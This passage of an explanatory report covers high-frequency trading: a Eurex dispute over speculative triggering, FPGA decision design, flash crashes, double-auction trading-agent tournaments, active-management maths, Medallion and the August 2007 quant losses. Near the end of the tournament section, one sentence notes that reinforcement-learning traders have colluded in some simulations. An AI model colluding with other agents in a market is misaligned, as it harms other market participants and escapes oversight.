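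Mosaic first claimed that the method gained 3.2 nanoseconds. It tried the method in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024, and says its chance of being first into the order book for futures on the German DAX index rose from 7% to 28%. Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and again a fourfold increase in success.

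Both time gains are technically plausible. Mosaic says its rivals sent part of the message in advance. That part is normally eight bytes long and takes 6.4 nanoseconds to send on a 10-gigabit line. Even the smaller gain could be decisive, because when Deutsche Börse measured messages on the same switch, none overtook an earlier one that was more than 3 nanoseconds ahead.

The effect on Mosaic's success is harder to judge. If around ten firms were equally fast, each would win about 10% of the time, so 7% is believable for a firm without the advantage. If Mosaic alone had gained 3.2 nanoseconds, it should probably have won more than 28% of the time, though the result would make sense if several rivals were using the same method, as Mosaic alleges. But the result comes from ten sessions run by one side in a dispute, and nobody seems to have published an independent test. The estimates of the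 money at stake are rougher still. Global Trading gives €75 million both as the loss to market participants and as Mosaic's own annual shortfall, and later reports up to €100 million for participants in general.

Eurex rejects the accusation. It allows what it calls advanced speculative triggering, and says the limit did not apply to the bytes before a frame because they are not a frame. It also says its checks found no abuse and the practice accounts for a small share of trading. Vincent Akkermans, a developer at the trading firm Optiver until 2018, told Global Trading that he was inclined to believe the exchange. He said his colleagues had known they could spoil a message at the last moment, but they also knew the rules forbade it and meant to send only valid messages. Mosaic obtained an expert opinion from a network-testing laboratory at the University of New Hampshire, which said the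 fragments did not comply with the Ethernet standard.

The courts have not settled the matter. In December 2024 the Wiesbaden Administrative Court ruled that Mosaic had no standing to make the state supervisor intervene, because German law requires the supervisor to act only in the public interest. The court did not rule on the allegations. Mosaic complained to the European Securities and Markets Authority in February 2025.

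In a December 2025 notice to traders, Eurex (2025) announced that from 20 April 2026 the same numerical limits would cover every packet its equipment detected, including incomplete ones. It said it had permitted custom signal patterns that reduced delay, as long as they broke no other rule, and had not yet set a specific limit on them. This supports Mosaic's claim that the old limit left some of this traffic out, and is consistent with Eurex's claim that the traffic was allowed. Traders who spoke to Global Trading called the new limit an effective ban, while Eurex said it did not prohibit advanced speculative triggering.

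Eurex (2026) still listed the change for 20 April. Global Trading's sources expected the exchange's nanosecond data to show quickly whether the fastest reactions had slowed, but neither side appears to have published a before-and-after comparison. According to headlines in Global Trading, the New York Stock Exchange, Hong Kong's exchange and the Chicago options exchange Cboe had clarified by February 2026 that they ban corrupted speculative triggering. PolicyRisk's *SEC Hits Pause on Cboe's Anti-Disruptive Trading Rule* reports that US regulators suspended Cboe's rule on 20 March. The rule covered disruptive trading in general, so the suspension provides little evidence about this technique.

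### How a slow model can control a fast rule

Taibi and colleagues describe FPGAs as devices for simple conditional logic, such as checking whether a price or quantity has passed a threshold. A chip that completes one step every 3 nanoseconds can carry out about 13 consecutive steps in 40 nanoseconds. It can make many comparisons at once within each step, but 13 steps are too few for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

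The threshold itself, however, can come from a much larger calculation. Imagine a system that trades a share when an index future moves. A slower program keeps an up-to-date estimate, S, of what the share is worth. The future then moves by x, and each dollar of movement in the future usually moves the share by β dollars. If a is the best ask and k is the cost of trading plus the smallest profit worth having, the system should buy when:

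S + βx > a + k

Everything except x is known before the future moves. The slower program can therefore rearrange the formula in advance and give the chip a single number:

x > (a + k − S)/β

Say the ask is $100.02, k is one cent, S is $100.00 and β is 0.5. The chip then buys if the future rises by more than 0.03/0.5, or six cents. If the slower program raises its estimate S to $100.02, the threshold drops to two cents. The chip makes the same comparison but now buys after smaller rises. It would take the same time whether S came from a sum with five inputs or from a neural network.

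The stored threshold is right only while the other numbers stay the same, and in a busy market several may change before the slower program can update it. Preparing an answer for every combination of events soon becomes impossible, since ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Designers therefore have to choose a few facts for the chip to check at the last moment. A large model can control the fast rule, but it cannot react to everything that might change in the final microsecond.

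Some evidence suggests that firms divide the work this way. Global Trading describes large firms combining an FPGA for the fastest decisions with other processors for risk calculations and prediction, though much of its information comes from companies that sell the hardware. Deutsche Börse also assumes a fast path and a slow one when it advises its customers to use the early markers for their quickest decisions, but to process all the updates that follow to keep an accurate picture of the order book, and to confirm their trades through a slower connection. Neither source indicates how sophisticated the slower programs are.

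Taibi and colleagues looked for differences in the trading itself. They analysed reactions to trades in Euro STOXX 50 futures, which follow an index of large eurozone companies, between January and August 2025. One of the three works at Deutsche Börse, which supplied the data. They sorted the reactions by speed:

| Group | Reaction time | Where times cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-fast, assumed to use FPGAs | Under 1 microsecond | 0.11–0.12 microseconds |
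| High-frequency, assumed to use software | 1–10 microseconds | 4.4–4.8 microseconds |
| Everyone else | Over 10 microseconds | Mostly 107–218 milliseconds |

The ultra-fast group produced about six times as much activity as the high-frequency group. For each reaction, the researchers compared the price at the original trade, at the reaction and 15 seconds later. They counted movement towards the later price as signal and movement away from it as noise. The group that took a few microseconds had the highest median ratio of signal to noise. The ultra-fast group's median was lower, about the same as the slowest group's.

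If slower models were passing good 15-second forecasts to the fastest chips, we might expect the ultra-fast group to score higher. Its low score suggests that much of its activity uses information that is useful only very briefly, such as an outdated quote. That activity can still be profitable, because a firm can earn money from a price gap that closes within microseconds, whatever the price does later. The researchers also could not see the programs, so they inferred the technology from reaction times, and one firm may well appear in all three groups.

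### Are sudden price spikes the work of simple machines?

If many firms use simple rules and the same few signals, they may all buy or sell at once. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013) that this was already happening. They found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in US share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. In each, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

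Johnson and colleagues argue that a machine that must act within a fraction of a second can process little information, so it has only a few simple strategies to choose from. When there are many more machines than strategies, large groups of them use the same one, and their orders arrive together and push the price sharply in one direction. The researchers showed that a model of such a crowd could produce jumps like those in the data, but their price records could not show who had traded or why.

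Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had already offered another explanation for such events. They studied four especially volatile months and found that intermarket sweep orders had started about two-thirds of the crashes. Under Regulation NMS, an exchange normally has to check whether another exchange has a better price before filling an order. A trader who marks an order as a sweep takes over that responsibility, and the exchange fills the order immediately from its own book. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep can fill at many worse prices on one exchange while better prices beyond the top of the book on other exchanges go unused.

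Suppose a fund sells 6,000 shares with a sweep order when buyers are bidding for 500 at each price. The order uses up twelve price levels in a row. If the gaps between them are wide enough, the price drop meets Johnson's definition of a crash, although there was only one seller and a person may have decided to sell.

That seriously weakens the claim that the spikes reveal a crowd of machines. Crowds could still play a part, because about a third of the crashes began in some other way, and fast traders who withdraw their quotes can make a sweep's effect much worse. The London race data are better evidence that machines converge on the same trade. But the average race was worth only about half a tick per share, so most of this crowding causes neither a crash nor a spike.

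## Simple and complex traders in controlled tournaments

Tournaments are a good place to find out whether elaborate trading programs earn more than simple ones, and why. Researchers can read each program's code, whereas in real markets they have to infer what a program computes from the timing and prices of its orders. They can also change one condition, such as the mix of opponents, and rerun the market thousands of times to see how profits respond.

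### The Santa Fe tournament

In 1990 and 1991 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a contest between trading programs. According to the institute's guide for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the organisers wanted to learn whether complex strategies would beat simple ones and whether a program could profit from information about its opponents.

The programs traded imaginary tokens in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices. Each buyer had a private value for every token it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every token it could sell. If a seller's token cost 100 and sold for 175, the seller made a profit of 75. In each cycle, the programs named their prices at the same time. Then the buyer with the highest bid could accept the lowest offer, or the seller with the lowest offer could accept the highest bid.

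A program could learn a lot about its opponents because values and costs stayed the same for several trading periods and every bid and offer carried the name of the program that made it. Most order books today don't show who placed each order. The institute divided $10,000, some of it from IBM, among entrants in proportion to their trading profits, so they had a reason to earn as much as they could and not merely to finish first.

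*Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared the 30 programs that took part. A simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that predicted prices statistically, calculated optimal bids or used sophisticated learning algorithms.

The economist Todd Kaplan wrote the winning program. It waited while the others bargained, and entered when the best bid and the best offer were close together or when the price on offer was already good. Suppose the best bid is 180 and the best offer is 200. A buyer that has been waiting can bid 181. If nobody bids higher, only that buyer has the right to accept the offer of 200, so it gets the token at a price the other buyers bargained down.

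Researchers now call this program the Kaplan Sniper, but it did not win through speed. The organisers divided time into steps and broke ties at random, so a program gained nothing by answering sooner than its rivals. The guide had mentioned the strategy of hanging behind the leaders and then jumping in, and warned that it required good knowledge of how the others would behave, but Kaplan's program succeeded with a few crude tests.

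The rule cannot work for every program, though. A program that waits for good offers needs other programs to make them. As waiting programs replace the ones that haggle, there are fewer offers to take, and a market of only waiting programs would tend to stall until near the end of the period. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that the varied field at Santa Fe achieved nearly 100% of the possible gains from trade. The sniper succeeded in that field partly because many of its opponents made frequent offers.

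### How the best-known public algorithms work

Most later contests copy an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each trader receives an order to buy or sell, with a secret limit price. A buyer with a limit of 100 who pays 90 makes a profit of 10. The limits together determine the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Like brokers carrying out clients' instructions, the traders choose a price but do not decide whether the asset is worth having.

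In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced a "zero intelligence" trader, known as ZIC. A ZIC buyer picks a random price between the lowest possible price and its limit. Gode and Sunder found that markets full of these traders achieved about the same share of the possible gains as markets full of people. Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that this depended on the supply and demand curves they had chosen. When either curve is flat, ZIC prices can settle far from equilibrium. Still, a market can look efficient without sophisticated traders, so its efficiency is poor evidence that it has them.

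Cliff's own algorithm, ZIP (zero intelligence plus), keeps a profit margin and adjusts it after each event. A buyer with a limit of 100 and a margin of 20% bids 80. It lowers its margin if rivals are outbidding it and raises it if recent trades suggest it could pay less. A learning rate controls the size of each adjustment, so a rival's bid of 85 might move the buyer's bid only from 80 to 82.

GD, which Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut designed around the same time, uses past bids, offers and trades to estimate how likely other traders are to accept each price. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit. IBM researchers modified it and in 2002 produced GDX, which also accounts for what it could earn later if its current bid fails. The following invented example is for a buyer with a limit of 100.

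| Bid | Chance of acceptance | Profit if accepted | Expected profit from one attempt | Expected profit with a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 30 | 9 | 9 + 0.7 × 12 = 17.4 |
| 80 | 60% | 20 | 12 | 12 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 |
| 90 | 90% | 10 | 9 | 9 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 |

GD bids 80, which earns 12 on average. If the buyer will have another chance on the same terms, a failed bid still leaves it with an opportunity worth 12. GDX therefore starts at 70 and bids 80 only if that fails. GDX has a longer horizon than GD but must do more calculation before each bid.

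Perukrishnen Vytelingum's Adaptive-Aggressive (AA) algorithm dates from 2006. It estimates the equilibrium price from a moving average of recent trades and measures how widely prices vary around it. If its limit price would allow a profit at the equilibrium price, it can hold out for a better deal. If not, it bids more aggressively, because it will have difficulty trading at all.

ZIP, GD, GDX and AA all adapt, but none of them models individual opponents. GD's table of acceptance chances groups all the other traders together.

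### Machines against people

In 2001 Rajarshi Das and three colleagues at IBM put people and programs in the same market for what appears to have been the first time. The programs used ZIP or a modified version of GD. In each of six sessions, the researchers abruptly changed the equilibrium price three times. Both kinds of program consistently made significantly more money than the people, and they did about equally well against each other.

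The researchers had slowed the programs down, which brought their reaction times closer to those of people. According to *Fools Rush In* (Hanifan and Cartlidge, 2019), the fast versions slept for about a second between actions and the slow ones for about five. The programs' lead over people therefore suggests that they chose better prices as well as reacting faster. Six sessions cannot show how much of the lead came from speed and how much from pricing, and the people were competing in an unfamiliar laboratory market.

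Das and his colleagues predicted that machine superiority in such auctions could have a financial impact of billions of dollars a year. The experiment drew worldwide press coverage and interest from the industry. De Luca and Cliff (2011) later repeated it with AA in *Human-Agent Auction Interactions*. AA also beat the human traders, and De Luca and Cliff reported that it did better against them than ZIP, GD or GDX had.

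### A champion for each set of opponents

By then researchers had settled on a ranking, with AA first, then GDX, ZIP and ZIC. Each new algorithm had beaten the previous champion, but usually in a few thousand sessions with only one or two mixtures of traders. A common test gave half the buyers and half the sellers one algorithm and the rest the other.

Vach's 2015 master's thesis, summarised in Snashall and Cliff's *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019), varied the mixture of trading algorithms. When one trader in six used ZIP and the rest used AA, the ZIP trader achieved 99.5% of its expected profit and the AA traders 88.5%. Vach then tried AA, GDX and ZIP together in different proportions. GDX did best in 14 of the 25 mixtures with more than one kind of trader, AA in 10 and ZIP in one.

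Cliff's *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets* followed with more than 3.4 million simulated sessions. AA was competitive in traditional experiments, where all traders receive new orders at once and the equilibrium price rarely moves. It did badly when orders arrived at random times and the equilibrium price followed price movements from real markets. One of the traders that beat it under those conditions was Shaver, a program of a few lines that improves on the best current price by the smallest possible amount, if its limit allows.

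Snashall and Cliff suspected that AA had problems even in the traditional markets. They ran every possible mixture of four kinds of trader 100 times each, in a market with 16 buyers and 16 sellers. The four kinds were AA, GDX, ASAD (a close relative of ZIP), and either ZIP or ZIC. The study ran more than a million sessions, compared with fewer than 30,000 reported in the original publications on AA. The table gives the average percentage of the expected profit that AA and GDX achieved.

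| Market | Fourth trader | AA | GDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, new orders arrive together | ZIP | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| Stable, new orders arrive together | ZIC | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Stable, new orders arrive at random times | ZIP | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Stable, new orders arrive at random times | ZIC | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Changing equilibrium price | ZIP | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Changing equilibrium price | ZIC | 85.1 | 89.8 |

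In the first two rows, AA and GDX swap places because the researchers replaced a third participant. Supply, demand and the two algorithms themselves stayed the same. The differences in the stable markets were small, but GDX's lead in the changing markets was statistically significant in nearly every case.

Complex traders did better in the stable markets, where ZIP earned only about 70% of its expected profit and ZIC about 58%, far less than AA or GDX. However, the simulator gave every algorithm as long as it needed to calculate a price, and nothing else in the market changed in the meantime.

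The averages weight every mixture equally, but competition would make some mixtures more common than others. Vach's contests between AA and GDX suggest what might happen. GDX did better when AA traders made up half the market or more, but not when they made up a third or less. If traders gradually switched to whichever algorithm was earning more, AA would spread while it was rare and shrink once it was common. The market would end up with some of each, and selection could continue indefinitely without producing a winner.

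### What happens when computing takes time

Snashall and Cliff also timed the algorithms. GDX took 78 microseconds on average to respond to a change in the market, compared with about 6 for AA and 5 for ZIP. In a real market, a ZIP trader could act many times while GDX computed one price.

Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, built a simulator that accounted for this. Each trader ran as a separate thread, and the computer switched rapidly between threads, giving each about the same processing time. The market could now change while a trader was still calculating. Rollins and Cliff ran four contests between pairs of algorithms in both the old simulator and the new one. Each contest had 500 sessions for each of 19 ratios of one algorithm's traders to the other's, from 1:19 to 19:1. The algorithm whose traders made the higher average profit won the session.

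| Contest | Sessions won by the first algorithm when computing is free, out of 9,500 | Sessions it won when computing takes time |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIC | 7,095 | 7,370 |
| AA against ZIP | 7,581 | 4,383 |
| GDX against ZIC | 5,517 | 4,300 |
| GDX against ZIP | 6,538 | 2,574 |

Three of the four results reversed. GDX, which IBM's researchers had thought might be the best published algorithm, lost to ZIC, a random trader whose rule fits in one line of code. Rollins and Cliff rank the algorithms, from best to worst, as ZIP, AA, ZIC and GDX, and conclude that simpler, faster algorithms can outperform a sophisticated one.

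The mix of strategies still affected the results. Even in the new simulator, AA beat ZIP when a small minority of traders used AA, but lost when a majority did. In both simulators, GDX and ZIC each did better when they were in the minority.

### The trader that gives its profit away

*Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) extended the comparison to six algorithms and 1.14 million sessions. It added Shaver and an even simpler program called Giveaway, which always quotes its limit price. A Giveaway buyer with a limit of 100 bids 100, so it appears to offer to trade for no profit.

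In an order book, though, an order that meets a better price trades at that better price. If a seller is already asking 92, Giveaway bids 100, buys at 92 and earns 8. If the lowest offer is above 100, the bid waits in the book, and Giveaway earns nothing if a seller later accepts it. Like Kaplan's program, Giveaway profits from prices that others have quoted, and it never misses a profitable offer by holding out for a better one.

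When the equilibrium price kept moving and computing took time, Giveaway beat GDX by 13,538 sessions to 5,462 and ZIP by 9,835 to 9,165, but lost to AA by 8,773 to 10,227. Giveaway had also beaten GDX and ZIP with a moving price in the old simulator, where speed made no difference, and its lead over ZIP was larger there, at 11,858 to 7,142. Speed helped it against GDX, but its success against ZIP must have had another cause.

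Speed alone does not explain GDX's results either. With a moving price, GDX lost heavily to AA and Shaver when computing took no time. When computing took time, it beat AA by 10,303 sessions to 8,697 and Shaver by 16,375 to 2,625, even though it was by far the slowest of the three. Cliff and Rollins do not explain these reversals. Shaver may have lost because its fast traders outbid each other many times before GDX acted, which improved the prices available to GDX. Whatever the reason, the effect of slow computing depends on what the opponents do with the extra time.

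No algorithm beat all five others under these conditions. ZIP beat AA, AA beat Giveaway and Giveaway beat ZIP. The winners took only 51% to 54% of sessions, but with 19,000 sessions in each contest, these results are unlikely to be due to chance. When the equilibrium price stayed constant, AA beat all five opponents even if computing took time, though its contest with GDX was almost a tie.

Rankings can also depend on how researchers measure success. In the simulator that ignored computing time, Cliff and Rollins found that AA won 15,420 of 19,000 sessions against GDX when the price moved. Snashall and Cliff had found GDX ahead in changing markets in a version of the same simulator, but their markets contained four kinds of trader instead of two, and they averaged profits instead of counting wins. An algorithm that wins most sessions by a little but loses a few by a lot can rank first by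 wins and last by average profit, the measure investors would care about.

### When it pays to act later

Hanifan and Cartlidge studied speed in a more controlled way, keeping the old simulator but changing how often and in what order traders could act. They ran each version 100 times, with ten buyers, ten sellers and a fixed equilibrium price.

In the most realistic version of the simulation, a trader with half the reaction time could act twice as often. Reaction times, measured over 52 million calls to the programs, were 4.2 microseconds for Giveaway, 6.9 for Shaver, 7.1 for ZIC, 8.4 for ZIP and 9.5 for AA. These differences were too small to significantly affect most contests between pairs of algorithms. But AA, which had beaten Shaver when both acted equally often, earned significantly less than Shaver once the simulation accounted for AA's 38% longer reaction time.

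That result is uncertain because Cliff and Rollins found that AA still beat Shaver when computing took time, by 10,637 sessions to 8,363 with a fixed equilibrium price. They tested many mixtures of the two traders, while Hanifan and Cartlidge used equal numbers of each, and the two simulators handle time differently. A 38% difference in speed may matter, but these experiments do not establish which trader wins.

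Hanifan and Cartlidge also found cases in which traders did better by acting later. In another version, every trader acted once per round, but faster traders tended to act earlier. Shaver earned more against Giveaway when Shaver was slower, because Giveaway had already posted its generous prices by the time Shaver acted. Against ZIP, Shaver did better when it was faster. When every trader used AA, fast buyers earned more than slow ones, but slow sellers earned more than fast ones. Sellers in these markets could gain by waiting for better bids.

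A fast program can wait for others to quote and then respond immediately, which a slow program cannot do, so these cases do not mean that a slow computer is an advantage. In the experiments, a trader's speed also determined when it acted, so a fast program could not wait. Kaplan's program could wait, and it made its money by doing so. The best program may be one that can react quickly but has a good rule for when to hold back.

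### What the simulated markets leave out

Trading in these tournaments is much simpler than on a real exchange. A trader usually has one unit to buy or sell, and a client has already chosen the side and the limit price. The trader does not have to forecast news, manage a portfolio or decide how much to risk. In the studies by Snashall and Cliff and by Hanifan and Cartlidge, messages also reach the simulated exchange without delay. The contests therefore test how well an algorithm bargains, which is only part of what a trading firm's systems do.

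The reaction times depend on how the researchers wrote the programs. Snashall and Cliff wrote GDX to be easy to follow and made little effort to make it fast. They suggest that it could look up answers in a precomputed table. A trading firm that lost money because its algorithm took 78 microseconds would try that, and might keep most of GDX's better pricing with much less delay. The tournaments can show which fixed algorithm earns more, but because nobody rewrites a losing program between sessions, they leave out the research process that helped Automated Trading Desk outlast its algorithms.

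There is also less independent evidence than the millions of sessions suggest, because the five re-tests by Cliff, Hanifan and their co-authors all came from the University of Bristol and used versions of the same simulator, the Bristol Stock Exchange. Vach, working in Prague with different software, also found that AA's success depends on the mixture of traders, which is the best reason to think this result is not specific to one program.

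All the algorithms in these re-tests are small enough to describe in a paragraph, and most date from 1993 to 2006. The re-tests did not include neural networks trained on past order books, or the reinforcement-learning traders (programs that learn from the rewards of their own actions) that have colluded in some simulations. GDX had to recalculate the chances of its offers being accepted every time someone placed an order, whereas a trained network does most of its computing before the market opens. GDX's defeat is therefore weak evidence of how a trained network would do.

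## When better prediction pays without being first

Many trading firms make money by predicting whether an asset is worth buying, which the tournament algorithms never had to do. These firms hold positions for minutes, days or weeks, so a delay of a few milliseconds costs them little.

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes two kinds of fund that trade this way. Statistical arbitrage funds trade hundreds or thousands of shares, hold them for seconds to days, and mostly bet that recent price moves will reverse. Quantitative equity market-neutral funds tend to trade less often and also use company accounts, earnings forecasts and economic data. Both kinds buy some shares and sell others short, borrowing shares to sell in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They keep the two sides roughly equal, so market-wide moves have little effect on them.

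### Small edges and many bets

A single forecast in this business may be barely better than a coin toss. Suppose a trader wins or loses $1 on each bet and is right 51% of the time. The average gain is 2 cents a bet, while the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary, is about $1. After n independent bets, the expected profit is 0.02n dollars, but the standard deviation is only √n dollars, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The ratio of profit to risk is therefore:

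0.02n/√n = 0.02√n

After 100 bets the ratio is 0.2, and luck matters far more than skill. After 10,000 bets it is 2, and the trader comes out ahead about 98% of the time. A trader who was right 55% of the time would reach the same ratio after 400 bets, because multiplying the edge by five has the same effect as multiplying the number of bets by 25.

Richard Grinold published the general rule in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management":

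IR = IC × √N

IR, the information ratio, is a fund's average return above its benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. IC, the information coefficient, is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, 0.02 in the example. N is the number of independent bets. Trading costs reduce the edge on each bet. If each bet cost 1 cent, the trader would need four times as many bets to reach the same IR, and at 2 cents no number of bets would be enough.

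Independent bets are also hard to find. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005) show in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha* that when a fund's positions depend on a few shared factors, adding more stocks cannot raise the ratio above a fixed limit. If every pair of bets in the example had a correlation of just 0.01, the ratio after 10,000 bets would be 0.2 instead of 2, and more bets would never raise it above 0.2.

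Accuracy also varies over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes dividing the average IC by its standard deviation, and AlphaFocusIR's *The generalized fundamental law of active management* gives a formula that combines this variation with the number of shares. Suppose the average IC is 0.03 and its standard deviation is 0.1. For 500 shares, Grinold's rule gives a ratio of 0.67 per period, but the general formula gives 0.27. An unlimited number of shares would raise that only to about 0.3. Such a fund gains more from adding a signal unrelated to its existing ones than from applying an old signal to more shares.

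### What is known about Medallion

The most famous statistical fund is Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* gives its average return from 1988 to 2018 as 66% a year before fees, without a losing year. These figures became public in Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* gives a compound rate of 63.3%, before management fees but after trading costs. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* reports one losing year after fees.

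At 63.3% a year, $1 million would grow to about $4 trillion in 31 years. Medallion clearly did not reinvest its profits on that scale, so the percentage is the return on a limited amount of money.

Some of the best evidence of how the fund made its money comes from a US Senate inquiry into hedge funds' taxes. Peter Brown, Renaissance's co-chief executive, testified that without borrowing, the firm's models "produce modest returns with very low volatility". Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion's Returns* reports that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested. The firm made 26 to 39 million trades a year and held many positions for only a few seconds. That is at least 100,000 trades per working day, which agrees with testimony published by the Tax Policy Center.

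Borrowing on this scale can turn a small return into a spectacular one. Suppose the models earned 6% a year on everything the fund held, and loans cost 3%. These rates are invented. A fund with $1 of its own and $17 of loans would earn:

18 × 6% − 17 × 3% = 57%

Forecasts only slightly better than chance could produce such a return, but the profits would have to be very steady, because a fall of less than 6% in the value of the holdings would wipe out the fund's own money.

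The complexity of Medallion's models remains secret, so the fund is poor evidence that complexity is profitable. It is much better evidence that a firm can keep finding small, short-lived edges for three decades. The fund holds positions far longer than a microsecond race lasts, but not as long as a patient investor would.

Renaissance also runs larger funds for outside investors, with less remarkable results. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that in 2016 two of them returned 21.5% and 10.7% after fees, while Medallion returned 25% after higher fees, in a slow year for that fund. A likely reason for the difference is that large orders move prices, which limits how much a fund can profitably invest in a short-lived edge.

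### How a simple edge wore away

To see how competition affects this kind of trading, Khandani and Lo simulated a strategy that anyone could program. Every day, it compares the previous day's return on each share, R<sub>i</sub>, with the average return of all N shares, R<sub>m</sub>, and gives each share a weight of:

ω<sub>i</sub> = −(R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>m</sub>)/N

Suppose the average share rose 1% yesterday, while share A rose 3% and share B fell 1%. The strategy sells A short and buys an equal value of B. It makes money if these moves partly reverse, as they often do when a large seller has temporarily pushed a price down. By buying from that seller, the strategy supplies liquidity, much as a market maker does over shorter periods.

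| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match the 1998 return |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 5.5 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 |

Nobody could have earned the 1995 return, because the simulation excludes trading costs and the strategy would have had to trade 4,781 shares every day. Most of the profit came from the smallest companies, whose shares are the most expensive to trade. Trading costs also fell over the period, so the profit a real fund could keep probably fell by less than the table suggests. Even so, the edge shrank by about nine-tenths in 12 years.

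Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology, less volatile share prices and market changes such as decimal pricing. By early 2007, funds in the two most relevant categories of their database managed more than $160 billion. These changes happened together, so the simulation cannot separate their effects. *Short-Term Reversals* provides more direct evidence of competition by comparing different shares. Profits from reversals were close to zero in shares that had gained active institutional investors in the previous quarter, and larger in shares that had lost them.

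A fund with a shrinking edge can look for a better signal or borrow more to make larger bets on the old one. The leverage in the table is the total value of a fund's purchases and short sales divided by its own capital. Leverage multiplies both risk and return, so it doesn't improve the ratio of profit to risk. In 2006, the strategy could have matched its 1998 return by making its positions almost four times as large, but its daily returns would then have been about 2.4 times as volatile as in 1998.

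### The losses of August 2007

Over a few days in the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative funds suffered record losses. Khandani and Lo's simple strategy also lost heavily. They also calculated its returns with 8-to-1 leverage, roughly what it had needed in 2006 to match its 1998 return.

| August 2007 | Leverage of 2 to 1 | Leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7th | −1.16% | −4.64% |
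| Wednesday 8th | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9th | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10th | +5.92% | +23.67% |

Khandani and Lo suggest that the trouble began outside the share market, perhaps with losses on subprime mortgages, and that a large fund or a bank's trading desk quickly closed out a portfolio of shares to raise cash or reduce its risk. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had sold short pushed their prices up.

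Other funds held similar portfolios because they had tested similar ideas on the same historical data, often using the same commercial risk software. They lost money although nothing had happened to the companies they traded. Lenders' limits and the funds' own risk rules then led them to cut their positions too, which caused more losses. The selling had ended by Thursday night.

Price movements support this account. The S&P 500 rose on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall does not explain the losses, and losses caused by bad news about the companies would not have reversed on the Friday. The same strategy was also unharmed in August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets ruined the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. By 2007 there was more money in these strategies, and probably more borrowing.

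The evidence is still indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress, because the funds' own records are secret. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) analysed about 805 million trades made between July and September 2007. They found signs that funds had begun to unwind their positions in July. A short burst of selling followed on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers seem to have pulled back, which left fewer traders to absorb the sales.

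Borrowing affected which funds could wait for the rebound. In the simulation, a fund that started Tuesday with $100 of its own money and leverage of 8 to 1 had about $75 left on Thursday night. If it kept the same leverage, Friday's rebound took it back to about $93. If it halved its leverage on Thursday night, it recovered only to about $84. The forecasts were the same in both cases, and the difference came from how much the fund was still able or willing to borrow.

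The losses are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the forecasts. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a strategy that buys shares with odd serial numbers and sells short those with even ones. The strategy has no predictive power, but if several large funds used it and one had to close its positions quickly, the others would lose money. The same would happen with a strategy that predicted well. Hundreds of positions that had looked independent all depended on whether the other funds holding them would have to close them.

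The kind of depth these funds most obviously lacked was a model of other traders. Khandani and Lo suggest that the funds' risk models failed to account for how their own industry's trades affected prices. A fund that borrowed less for this reason would have reported lower returns than its rivals in the years before the crisis, and might have lost investors. Khandani and Lo call the result an arms race in leverage. It is the same prisoner's dilemma as the speed race, except that funds competed by borrowing more instead of by getting faster links.

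### Do more complex models predict better?

If familiar signals lose predictive power, more complex models might detect patterns that simple ones miss. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) make an unusually strong version of this claim in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They prove that simple models can greatly understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They also report that complex models predicted the US stock market better. The result matters to the industry, and Kelly works at AQR, a hedge fund firm.

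Their model decides each month how much to invest in the US market. It turns a small number of predictors into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features". Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. The model then estimates a coefficient for every feature from only 12 months of returns.

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, infinitely many combinations fit the past perfectly. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients, β, that minimize:

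Σ(actual return − predicted return)² + z · Σβ²

The left-hand sum penalizes errors, and the right-hand sum penalizes large coefficients by an amount that z controls. When z is almost zero, the method still chooses the smallest coefficients that fit the data. More features allow it to fit the past with smaller coefficients, which can keep its forecasts from swinging too much. This is why a model with far too many parameters by traditional standards might still predict well. However, *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows the same procedure, reports that the gains stop in practice at about 50 features per observation, or 600 for 12 months of data.

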